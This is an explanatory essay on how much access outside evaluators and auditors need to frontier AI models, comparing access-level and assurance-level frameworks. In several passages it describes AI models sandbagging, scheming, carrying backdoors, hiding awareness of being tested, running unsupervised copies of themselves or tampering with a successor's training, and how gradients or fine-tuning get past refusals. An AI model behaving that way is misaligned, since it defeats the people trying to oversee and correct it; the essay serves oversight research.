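# Matching the Depth of Model Access to Deployment Risk in AI Oversight

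## What access to a model means, and who asks for it

Companies that build large AI models let outside organisations test them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, usually shortly before release. The testers' level of access affects what they can establish. Some get a query interface much like a paying customer's. Others get access to the model's internal numerical states, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or the code, data and records of its training. Developers, evaluators and governments disagree about how much access oversight requires, and particularly about whether higher-stakes deployments should require deeper access.

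The argument is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. They reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documents about how a model was developed. But in October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive access like an employee's.

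### One prompt, followed through

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, separates the model, meaning the trained network and its weights, from the system, which adds an interface, data feeds and safety filters. When an evaluator types "How do I pick a pin-tumbler lock?" into a chat window, the system may put the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the question. It may also run the text through a classifier that blocks some requests. An outsider who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether the filter or the model produced it. An evaluator with more control can read the system prompt, see the filter's output, or switch the filter off and ask again.

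If the question gets through, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model may handle as "com", "put" and "ation". Each token becomes a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Every layer adjusts them, partly by using information from the other tokens. The intermediate values are called activations. They depend on the input, while the weights used to compute them stay the same from one prompt to the next.

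Someone who can read a model's activations can train a probe on them, which is a small classifier that learns to predict some feature of the model's processing, such as whether it represents the request as harmful. Someone who can write to the activations can set a group of them to zero (an ablation) and see how the answer changes, or paste in activations from a different prompt. Read and write access need not go together. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher may learn something from an ablation without ever seeing the activations it removes, and may train a probe without viewing the exact values it learns from.

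The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, as a candidate for the next place in the text. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, "Sorry" with a logit of 3 and "First" with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 88% and 12%. At 0.5, they are about 98% and 2%, and at zero the software by convention always picks the token with the highest logit. At temperature zero, an evaluator who sees only the text will record a refusal every time. An evaluator who can read the probabilities, or their logarithms (log-probabilities), will immediately see the 12% for "First", and one who controls the sampling can pick "First" and see what kind of answer follows.

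The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one until the answer is complete. Many models write out a passage of reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The developer decides whether outsiders see all of it, a summary or none of it.

None of this changes the weights, but an evaluator may want to work on those too. Gradients show how a small change in each weight or input value would affect a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a refusal. Attack programs use them to find inputs that break a safeguard. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights. An evaluator could use it to undo the training behind the refusal and check whether the model still has the knowledge. An easier way to check is to ask the developer for a helpful-only model, a version that was never trained to refuse.

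### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box

The usual names for these sets of permissions come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defined them in the form that much later work builds on. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, which in recent practice sometimes include the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internals or controls, such as log-probabilities or a limited form of fine-tuning. White-box access allows full use of activations, gradients and fine-tuning. Each level includes the ones before it. In the lock-picking example, a black-box evaluator can reword the question many times, a grey-box evaluator can also see how close the model came to answering each time it refused, and a white-box evaluator can try to find and remove whatever inside the network produces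 the refusal.

Outside-the-box access, a term Casper and colleagues introduced, covers training code, data, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. Brundage and colleagues add many other items, including records of computing use, board minutes, incident reports and interviews with staff. Outside-the-box access is a separate dimension rather than a fourth step, because an auditor could read every training log and still be unable to prompt the model.

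Papers differ in how they use these labels. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still uses them much as Casper and colleagues did. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for someone who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but cannot see the model's internals. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify several items differently from Brundage and colleagues, although the two papers appeared in the same month and share two authors.

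| What the evaluator gets | Casper and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Raw chain of thought | not placed | grey-box | black-box | grey-box |
| Helpful-only model | not placed | outside-the-box | black-box | not placed |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | white-box | outside-the-box | grey-box | grey-box |
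| Training data | outside-the-box | outside-the-box | separate category, "model information" | white-box |

So readers learn little from a statement that an evaluator "had grey-box access" unless it lists the permissions. Such a statement also omits how long the evaluator had. Charnock and colleagues reasonably treat the length of an evaluation as part of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week of white-box access may yield less than a month of queries if the evaluators spend most of that week getting their tools to run.

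### Using the weights and holding a copy

Evaluators can do white-box work without possessing the weights, as long as they can run computations on them. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders run whatever analyses they like through the developer's interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In their comparison of techniques, this permits everything that unrestricted white-box access permits except copying the model. That exception matters a great deal for security, because whoever holds a copy can run the model anywhere, train away its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it.

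The idea behind such arrangements goes back to a proposal about customers' access to models, *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, wrote it when AI researchers mostly debated which models and code to publish. He argued that this question was too narrow because a model is both information, stored in a file that people can copy, and a tool that they can use. A developer can therefore let people use a model without giving them the file. He called this kind of controlled interaction structured access. It limits how people may use a model and stops them from modifying or reproducing it to get around those limits. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach through an online interface under rules that OpenAI could monitor and revise.

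He thought withholding bits of information was a poor substitute. When Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a replacement for that code could use the model in full, while the rest could get no text out of it at all.

Outside scrutiny was a side topic in Shevlane's chapter, but he suggested that a researcher could send the developer an interpretability tool (a program for analysing a model's inner workings) and have the developer run it and return the results. Bucknall and Trager then made outside research their main subject. They asked what minimum access each type of safety research needs and proposed dedicated "research APIs" (an API is an interface that lets programs query a model).

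This mainly concerns closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study its internals, but developers of open-weight models usually don't publish the training data and code, their internal test results or the reasoning behind their decisions.

### Who wants access, and for what

Contracted evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, work by agreement with the developer. Apollo looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own. The developer uses evaluators' findings to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and often includes them in the document it publishes alongside the model. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do similar work, mostly on a voluntary basis; Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that the institute assessed between 2023 and 2025. The weakness of these arrangements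 is that they depend on the developer's goodwill, since a company that dislikes the results can give less access next time. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore asks that evaluators' pay not depend on their findings and that evaluators disclose what access they had.

Auditors have a broader role. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit, by their definition, examines a company's activities, records and technology to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Those others include customers deciding whether to build on a model, investors, and insurers pricing the risk. They cannot inspect the evidence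 themselves, so they need to know how much the auditor saw.

Regulators want to know whether a company is complying with the law, and may use the answer to impose a fine or assign blame after an accident. According to Brundage and colleagues, they seldom carry out audits themselves and depend largely on what companies and auditors tell them. *AI Forensics* uses an outside regulator called in after an incident as its typical example of a black-box investigator, who can look deeper only with the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

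Independent researchers have no contract and no legal powers. They study questions that nobody commissioned and report their results to the public and other scientists. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that these researchers risk legal claims for breaking a company's terms of service, and that a number of commenters proposed a safe harbour, a legal shield for research into AI risks. Lack of access also affects what they study. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and found that 26 of the 37 by company researchers relied solely on models the researchers had internal access to, compared with 1 of the 18 by academics. Seven of the 12 researchers they interviewed, all primarily academics, said that access often determined whether a project went ahead.

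*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes a more general version of the same pattern, in which internal teams may see everything while outside researchers often have only the deployed product. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, calls this difference a "model access gap". Access parity would close it by giving outside evaluators the same access as comparable insiders.

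### Three meanings of "stakes"

People who want to match access to the stakes define the stakes differently. Often they mean what the model could do if someone elicited its full capabilities, such as help to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. These capabilities do not depend on whether anyone outside the company ever uses the model. Charnock and colleagues base access on capability when they suggest the lightest of their formal access levels for a minor update and the deepest for a step-change in capabilities.

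Others mean the deployment, that is, who uses the system, for what, with which tools and behind which safeguards. The same model can power both a homework helper and a program that sorts patients in an emergency department, and Hurel and colleagues note that such systems have different risk profiles. The stakes of a deployment can be high even when the model's abilities are ordinary.

The third meaning is easy to overlook because nothing has been released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with helpful-only versions, and the system may have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. Customers, journalists and rival firms also have no chance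 to find problems with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites evidence that companies already use systems internally, sometimes long before releasing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise in this period. For example, a model with bad goals might start running unsupervised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. A test of the final version just before release would come too late to prevent this.

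One of the three can be high while another is low. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own engineers has no outside users to endanger directly, but the model's capability and internal permissions may both be at their highest. An older model that screens job applicants can directly harm people outside the company, though its capability and internal permissions may both be low. The three also call for different kinds of access. Finding out what a model can do requires working on the model itself, perhaps with fine-tuning, while the safety of a deployment depends partly on its filters and tools. For internal use, an evaluator would want to know which permissions the model has and whether anyone reads the logs, which access to the weights won't reveal.

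## The case for scaling access with risk

Deep access costs money and creates security risks. Somebody has to build secure interfaces, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, and each person who can reach a model's internals could leak them or lose a password. People who want access to scale with deployment risk would accept the expense and security risk where a missed danger could do great harm, but not for a small update to a model that evaluators already know well.

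Brundage and colleagues argue that the most thorough procedures should be reserved for the risks that worry stakeholders most and for situations where a company stands to gain a lot by cutting corners. Less thorough procedures can catch honest mistakes and confirm that a company is acting in good faith, but they are unlikely to expose fraud. Closer scrutiny gives outsiders much more confidence, but it takes up the company's staff time and lets more people see sensitive material. Where the risks are mild, these drawbacks can outweigh the extra safety. The incentive to cut corners is separate from the severity of the risk, since a company racing a rival to market has a reason to play down a bad result whatever its model can do.

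The argument has a simple arithmetic form. Deeper access is worth requiring when

p × d × H > C

Deeper access is worth its extra cost when *p* × *d* × *H* exceeds *C*. Here *p* is the probability that the model has some dangerous capability or flaw, *d* is the amount by which deeper access lowers the chance of missing it, *H* is the harm a miss would cause, and *C* is the extra cost, including expected losses from leaks. Suppose *p* is 1%, *d* is 10 percentage points, and *C* is $500,000, roughly the price difference between the two cheapest kinds of audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates. Since *p* × *d* is 0.001, deeper access is worth it only if the harm would exceed $500 million. Help with a biological weapon might well cause that much harm, but slightly worse homework advice would not.

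*C* also rises with the stakes, because a leak does more harm when the model is more dangerous. Proportionality therefore favours deep access to the riskiest models only if safeguards keep the expected harm from leaks low. Charnock and colleagues think they probably can, using measures that are routine in other industries, such as on-site document rooms, accounts that expire automatically and a division of duties among staff. The argument also depends on *d* being reasonably large, meaning that deeper access must catch dangers that queries miss.

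A sliding scale could still allow deep access to most frontier models. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of a May 2026 event, reports that tests run mostly through an API reveal less as models become more capable and adaptable. By this account, access has to deepen, but in proportion to "evaluation goals and associated risks". These risks could be those that the model poses to the world or those that access poses to the model, and proposals for proportionate access differ on which they use.

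### Three levels of access to a model

For evaluations of dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues tie access to how much more capable a model is than its predecessors. They distinguish three things a developer can give evaluators: access to the model, information about it, and time. Long documentation helps little if evaluators have only a few days, because they won't have time to read it. A developer that can't give them more time can partly make up for it by providing token probabilities, which yield a statistically firmer estimate from fewer samples. But none of the three can fully replace another. For example, even an evaluator who has the whole training dataset will find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, through queries.

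At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators have black-box access, along with the raw chain of thought, a helpful-only model, snapshots from different points in training and the ability to switch off the safety filters. The developer shows them the system prompt, lists its safeguards and says which topics covered in the training data have both peaceful and harmful uses. It only has to make assertions about its own tests, as OpenAI did when it attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update, or a new model that poses little risk of large-scale harm, and they expect evaluators to find only obvious vulnerabilities.

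AL2 adds access to token probabilities, sampling controls and the safety filters' responses, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. The developer also describes in detail how it ran its own evaluations. AL2 might suit a model with a significant jump in capability. Charnock and colleagues consider it clearly feasible because they think that it is unlikely to create serious security risks and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain.

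At AL3, evaluators can read and change activations, use gradients, test the safety filters separately from the model, and fine-tune with their own loss function (the formula that defines what training penalises). They receive a detailed breakdown of the training data and the full reports and transcripts of internal tests. AL3 might suit a step change in capability, particularly when the decision to deploy depends on the results. It might also suit cases where privacy-preserving tools can reliably support white-box work. This second condition is about feasibility, so a model could meet it without being especially dangerous.

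The boundaries between the levels are imprecise. Charnock and colleagues give no test score or amount of computing power that separates a "significant" jump from a "step change", and their detailed description of AL3 uses "significant jumps", almost the same words they use for AL2. The levels also differ little in time, with at least 20 business days for both AL1 and AL2 and an unspecified longer period for AL3. They based the levels mostly on what companies already do, what the most forthcoming companies have done, and what would go further, a ranking that follows the wording of the EU's code of practice. They added the link to risk later and more tentatively, which explains why "might be suitable" appears at every level.

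### Four levels of confidence in a conclusion

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, which depends on access as well as time, methods and independence. Each higher level rules out more of what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company and takes it for the whole. For instance, an auditor could correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled but never examine an internal research model with wider permissions. An auditor could also test a system whose filters the company loosens a week later.

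AAL-1, or limited assurance, takes a few weeks. Auditors query several versions of one system, with its chain of thought visible and the filters off if they wish, and take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find basic failures in safeguards and dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests. They can't detect deliberate concealment, capabilities that appear only with sophisticated prompting or training, or gaps between what the documents describe and what staff do. They can therefore offer only a narrow conclusion, such as that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

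An AAL-2 audit takes months and replaces much of that trust with direct evidence. Auditors have grey-box access, samples of logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and the company's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe). They interview staff in several departments and rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations. This can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and rules that nobody follows. An auditor could conclude, for example, that the company's capability tests gave the same results when repeated and that it followed its own release procedure. AAL-2 still misses long-running concealment and problems in systems that auditors did not sample.

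An AAL-3 audit lasts several years and gives auditors white-box access to every model and the authority to examine anything in the company. Auditors monitor continuously and look for undisclosed training runs through compute accounting, which tracks what the company's computing power was used for. They can then state that no such run exceeded an agreed size. They would catch most concealment, but not a sophisticated deception that compromised the monitoring or involved collusion among several parties.

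At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is actively trying to deceive them. Several teams with no shared dependencies work separately, inspections are unannounced, and hardware checks and tamper-evident logs replace records that staff could alter. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, where an auditor would have to check whether a developer had kept to a limit on computing power, even if the developer had tried to evade it. Entirely new methods of evasion, or chips compromised before delivery, could still defeat such a regime.

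In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, in both cases only if significant investment began soon.

| | Access Levels (AL) | AI Assurance Levels (AAL) |
|---|---|---|
| What a level grades | What evaluators receive | Confidence in the auditor's conclusion |
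| What evaluators examine | One model | One system at AAL-1, some company practices at AAL-2, the whole company from AAL-3 |
| Queries, raw chain of thought, filters off | AL1 | AAL-1 |
| Token probabilities | AL2 | AAL-2 |
| Activations and gradients | AL3 | AAL-3 |
| Staff interviews | Not included | Key staff at AAL-1, several departments at AAL-2, all relevant staff from AAL-3 |
| Time | At least 20 business days, longer at AL3 | Weeks, then months, then years |
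| Reliance on the company's word | Not graded | Heavy at AAL-1, almost none at AAL-4 |
| Reason to go higher | A larger jump in capability | More serious risks, or more to gain from cutting corners |
| Estimated cost | None given | $300,000–$600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, several million dollars a year above that |

The two scales place technical access to the model at similar points, but AL3 access is not enough to reach AAL-3. An evaluator who spent six weeks studying a model's gradients but never spoke to its developers could learn a great deal about that model and almost nothing about whether the company has a more dangerous one. Conversely, an auditor at AAL-2 can establish that a company followed its release procedure without examining the model's activations. Moving from AAL-3 to AAL-4 adds little depth of access to the model, and the extra confidence comes from evidence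 that is harder to fake. Deeper technical access alone is therefore not enough when the risk of a deployment depends partly on what a company might hide.

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The figures cover only the engagement and exclude any losses from a leak. Automation could lower the cost of an engagement, although rising stakes might justify spending the savings on more testing.

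### Only what the task needs

Bucknall and Trager propose "minimal sufficient access", under which a developer gives researchers only the access their project requires. Measuring what a model can do often takes little more than automated querying, preferably with some fine-tuning. Research on robustness, meaning how well a model withstands attacks and unusual inputs, also requires gradients. Interpretability research requires the most access, because researchers have to read and change both the weights and the activations. Under this rule, an interpretability team studying a harmless model could get deeper access than evaluators running a standard test on a dangerous one.

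Bucknall and Trager would also base access on trust, giving many researchers shallow access and reserving sensitive permissions for those who have established more trust, perhaps by signing confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's own research could weigh each project's benefits against its drawbacks. They acknowledge that someone would have to settle difficult questions, such as what counts as research and who qualifies for each tier.

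In 2023, Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API that would offer logits, control over sampling, fine-tuning, continued access to old model versions, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. They left out white-box access to weights and activations because these are sensitive and the methods that use them were still immature. They expected this to change. Their interviewees thought that querying was enough for many evaluations at the time but might not be for future models, and that interpretability could become crucial to evaluation if it matured.

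*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies a similar rule, which security engineers call least privilege, to the people within an audit. Each person gets only the access their work requires, which can be very deep for a few people and shallow for their colleagues. Generalist auditors read policies and finance records through ordinary corporate systems. Technical evaluators can work with the model weights, but only in a clean room with no outside network and no way to export data.

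Minimal access works well when evaluators know what they are looking for, but in an open-ended search, an auditor who must justify each permission in advance cannot easily follow an unexpected lead. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change the scope of their work as they go, because important problems may come to light only partway through. A developer that alone decides how much access is sufficient can also keep it too limited for evaluators to find anything embarrassing.

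The rule is compatible with scaling access by stakes if the stakes determine which questions evaluators must answer and those questions determine what access they get. For a minor update, evaluators may only need to ask whether the model gives dangerous help on request. For a far more capable model, they may also have to ask whether it is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on their tests). Charnock and colleagues suggest access to activations because probes may help reveal sandbagging.

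### The Access–Risk Matrix

In the framework that Hurel and colleagues developed at RUSI, "risk" mainly means the security risk of giving someone access. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, consulted 39 experts in all from AI companies, evaluators, government and cybersecurity, and had participants and other specialists review the drafts. Google supported the project. The framework covers only closed models, and only access by evaluation companies and independent researchers, not by regulators or the police.

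The matrix's rows list types of access, such as querying the model, reading its internals, changing its internals and seeing its training data. Its columns list security problems, including theft of the model, tampering with it, bypassing its safeguards, accidental leaks and logins that stay active after the work has ended. Each combination that applies gets a rating. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that an attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that it meaningfully helps an attacker, and "low" means that its contribution is indirect or limited. Hurel and colleagues base the ratings on published research, reported incidents and the experts' judgement, and call them indicative.

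The risk ratings only partly match the black-box to white-box scale. Query access is rated high for bypassing safeguards and medium for theft, because someone can train an imitation on a model's answers. Reading the model's internals is rated high for theft. Changing them is the riskiest type of access overall, even though it includes fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL2.

A developer that receives a request would look up the type of access in the matrix, see which problems it makes more likely and choose controls to match. If evaluators ask to fine-tune a model, the matrix lists tampering, weakened safeguards and lingering access. Hurel and colleagues recommend an isolated environment, time-limited access and credentials that expire automatically. Their table of controls has no entry for tampering, although it is the threat most specific to write access. They also recommend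 that the field adopt one vocabulary for access levels, match access to the purpose of each evaluation, and revise the ratings as incidents and experience accumulate.

The matrix does not measure how dangerous the model is. Fine-tuning gets the same rating whether the model can barely write code or can run a cyberattack by itself. A developer can therefore use the matrix to decide how carefully to grant access but not how much access the public interest requires. Used alone, it could even lead a cautious developer to refuse the deepest access, which carries many of the worst ratings. Hurel and colleagues do not intend this. They want a shared framework that makes evaluation possible, and they explicitly leave "sufficient access" undefined.

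They also borrow the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but their AL3 includes the weights and the full training data, while the original lists only activations, gradients and a breakdown of the datasets. A developer and an evaluator could agree on "AL3" and mean quite different kinds of access, and the difference matters most for the risk of theft.

### Which models must meet which level

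Neither Charnock and colleagues nor Brundage and colleagues give a firm schedule of which kinds of model require which level of access. Charnock and colleagues leave it to future work to say when evaluators need deeper access, whether that depends on the level of risk or on the method of evaluation. They based their levels on public information about current practice, which may be incomplete, and they expect the levels to need correction as practices change. The phrase "appropriate" access in the EU's code can also be read in more than one way.

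Brundage and colleagues go a little further, recommending AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that released a system within the past year that was less than three months behind the best at the time. They consider it neither desirable nor realistic to be much more prescriptive, because many factors bear on the choice. Auditors are scarce, and demand they cannot meet encourages them to cut corners. A legal requirement for AAL-4 would be meaningless while nobody can perform such an audit. Existing rules also provide little to audit against, because they mostly require companies to have some safety policy without specifying what it must achieve. Brundage and colleagues would start with government purchasing, with stronger audit requirements for systems used in fields such as health and defence. Laws could later attach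 different assurance levels to different thresholds.

These were good reasons not to write a detailed schedule into law in January 2026. Without one, though, the proportional view establishes only that access should increase with risk from some minimum, and somebody still has to choose the level for each model. Charnock and colleagues largely leave that choice to companies, which can select access that fits "their specific priorities and risk profiles". A developer that prefers AL1 has an incentive to describe its new model as a minor update. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. They would also have an independent body oversee the auditors. But they set access according to the risks that people believe a system poses before the audit, and the audit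 may show that those beliefs were wrong.

A scale based on capability jumps also leaves out two of the three kinds of stakes. Giving an existing model new tools and wider permissions doesn't change its underlying capability, but a failure could then do much more damage. A model that a company keeps for its own engineers may never go through the release that would prompt an evaluation.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), again with Jacob Charnock as first author, addresses the second gap. It recommends that frontier developers start hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access now. The assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and should cover at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. The recommendation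 applies to frontier developers in general, without first requiring a step change. This is compatible with proportionality if internal use at every frontier company is already risky enough to justify deep access. The scale would then still distinguish frontier developers from other developers, but it would distinguish much less between frontier models.

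## The case for deep access to every frontier model

Some evaluators and researchers want outside evaluators to have deep access to every frontier model by default, whether the developer plans to sell it to the public, license it to a few customers or keep it for its own engineers. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 calls on all frontier companies to embed independent evaluators. Planned use is a poor guide to how much access evaluators need, partly because a model may not be used as planned. Casper and colleagues point out that harmful abilities suppressed in training can resurface if someone leaks the weights, publishes them or lets customers fine-tune the model.

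Their 2024 paper also supplies most of the technical argument for this view.

### Why querying a model is not enough

Casper and colleagues start from governments' goals for audits, which were to get trustworthy assessments of possible harm and explanations of automated decisions. A weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public and regulators false grounds to trust a system and lets a careless developer advertise the audit. So it matters whether an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can meet these goals.

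Proponents of deep access think that querying a model isn't enough to audit it, mainly because there are far too many possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. If an auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and gets no dangerous answers, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the model answers dangerously less than once in 1,000 such prompts. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and a single phrase may trigger a backdoor. Although queries can prove that a failure exists, no finite number of them can rule out failures without further assumptions.

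The results can also mislead. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the flaw. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is still biased. Asking a language model to explain itself helps little, because the reasons it gives often don't match how it reached the answer. When auditors do find a failure, they can learn little about its cause from queries, so developers usually train the model on the failing examples and hope that this fixes the rest.

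White-box access gives auditors better ways to search for failures. They can use gradients directly in attacks, while a black-box attacker has to estimate them from many queries. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's gradients, then trying the attacks on the closed models. Auditors can also attack the activations directly. A failure that only a very unusual sentence would trigger may be easier to provoke by altering the model's internal representation of a concept. If the model withstands this, auditors have stronger grounds for confidence in it.

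Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of interpretability with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. A model might, for example, answer differently once a user has said they are conservative or liberal. A black-box auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering, while a white-box auditor can train a probe on the model's internal activations to predict which politics the user stated. If no probe can do this, the model probably isn't using the information. This is better evidence than a set of harmless examples, although a probe can also fail because it is too weak, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

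Fine-tuning lets auditors look for abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues maintain that white-box audits find more problems even in a system the public will only query, so these advantages don't depend on customers getting the same access.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look. If they learn that an unrepresentative group rated the model's answers during training, they know which social biases to test for. If the company has already tested something thoroughly, they can focus elsewhere. The developer's code can also save them the weeks or months it can take to find the right settings for fine-tuning a model. Training data can reveal problems that nobody has thought to ask the model about, and Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful content and child-abuse material in widely used datasets. Records also let auditors trace a risk to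 a particular decision, and Casper and colleagues expect developers who know this to take fewer risks.

### Why Casper and colleagues think the security risk is manageable

The benefits of deep access would not justify the risk if audits regularly leaked models. Casper and colleagues reply that de facto white-box access keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Where they need unrestricted access, they could work on site in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts and professional rules, which financial auditors already work under, would add a legal deterrent.

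Casper and colleagues compare the risk of giving auditors deep access with the risk that companies already accept from their own employees. Employees may even pose the greater risk for some kinds of knowledge, since rivals constantly try to hire them. But Casper and colleagues concede two of the comparison's weaknesses. An interface that returns the wrong combination of a model's internal values could let someone reconstruct its weights, and without legal support, a company may have less control over a visiting auditor than over an employee.

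The paper's evidence about models is dated. Its examples include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and it predates the models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Its attacks on GPT-4 therefore don't measure how easily anyone could break a current model. The argument about finite queries doesn't depend on the model, and it gets stronger as models accept longer inputs. When the paper was written, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone beyond queries and limited documents. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues could cite tests by the British and American government institutes, and pilots with METR and Apollo Research, as examples of deeper access.

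### From better audits to a default

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should have more access when people want more scrutiny. This is not a universal rule, and a supporter of a sliding scale could accept it. Apollo Research, three of whose staff were among the paper's co-authors, wrote in a 2024 summary that rigorous evaluation probably requires white-box techniques "especially for the most dangerous systems". The case for making deep access the default for every frontier model depends on a further claim, that case-by-case decisions tend to produce too little access.

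There are good reasons to expect shallow access when the developer decides how much to give. Casper and colleagues note that deep access could expose a company to lawsuits and embarrassment. They also cite Google's lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, when the company maintained that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues worried that shallow audits would become the norm simply by coming first. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the body through which leading developers coordinate on safety, says its members "may" engage outside assessors, at a depth that depends on the model, the deployment, the assessors' qualifications and the risk. Those factors are sensible, but the company being assessed is the one that weighs them.

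Scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they didn't intend, makes the incentive problem worse. Companies fix bugs that annoy customers because those bugs cost them money. But as Apollo Research argues in a proposal for outside assessments of training runs, a company may have no product reason to look for scheming that is hard to see in the finished model. If deep access were the default, the decision to grant it would be made before anyone had a release date to defend.

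### What Apollo Research and AVERI asked for in May 2026

By 2026, evaluation awareness had become a leading reason to want access to models' activations. Apollo Research wrote the policy paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) with AVERI, an organisation that promotes frontier AI auditing but doesn't mainly aim to be the auditor (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). The paper deals with tests for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly.

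A model that can deceive and recognise tests may behave well for evaluators and differently for everyone else. Sending more queries doesn't solve this, because each one is another test that the model may recognise. Reading the chain of thought reveals the model's suspicion only if the model writes it down. Anthropic's probes of its Mythos Preview model detected unspoken awareness of being tested about eight times as often as the model mentioned it. Apollo Research and AVERI conclude that evaluators must assume models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness affects every black-box result.

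The two organisations therefore ask for a fixed minimum: the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools, and intermediate activations. Versions with reduced safeguards, such as helpful-only models, may reveal tendencies towards deception or power-seeking that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Activations may reveal that a model has a deceptive goal or recognises a test, even when this never appears in its text. They also expect such signs to be harder for training to hide in the activations than in the text.

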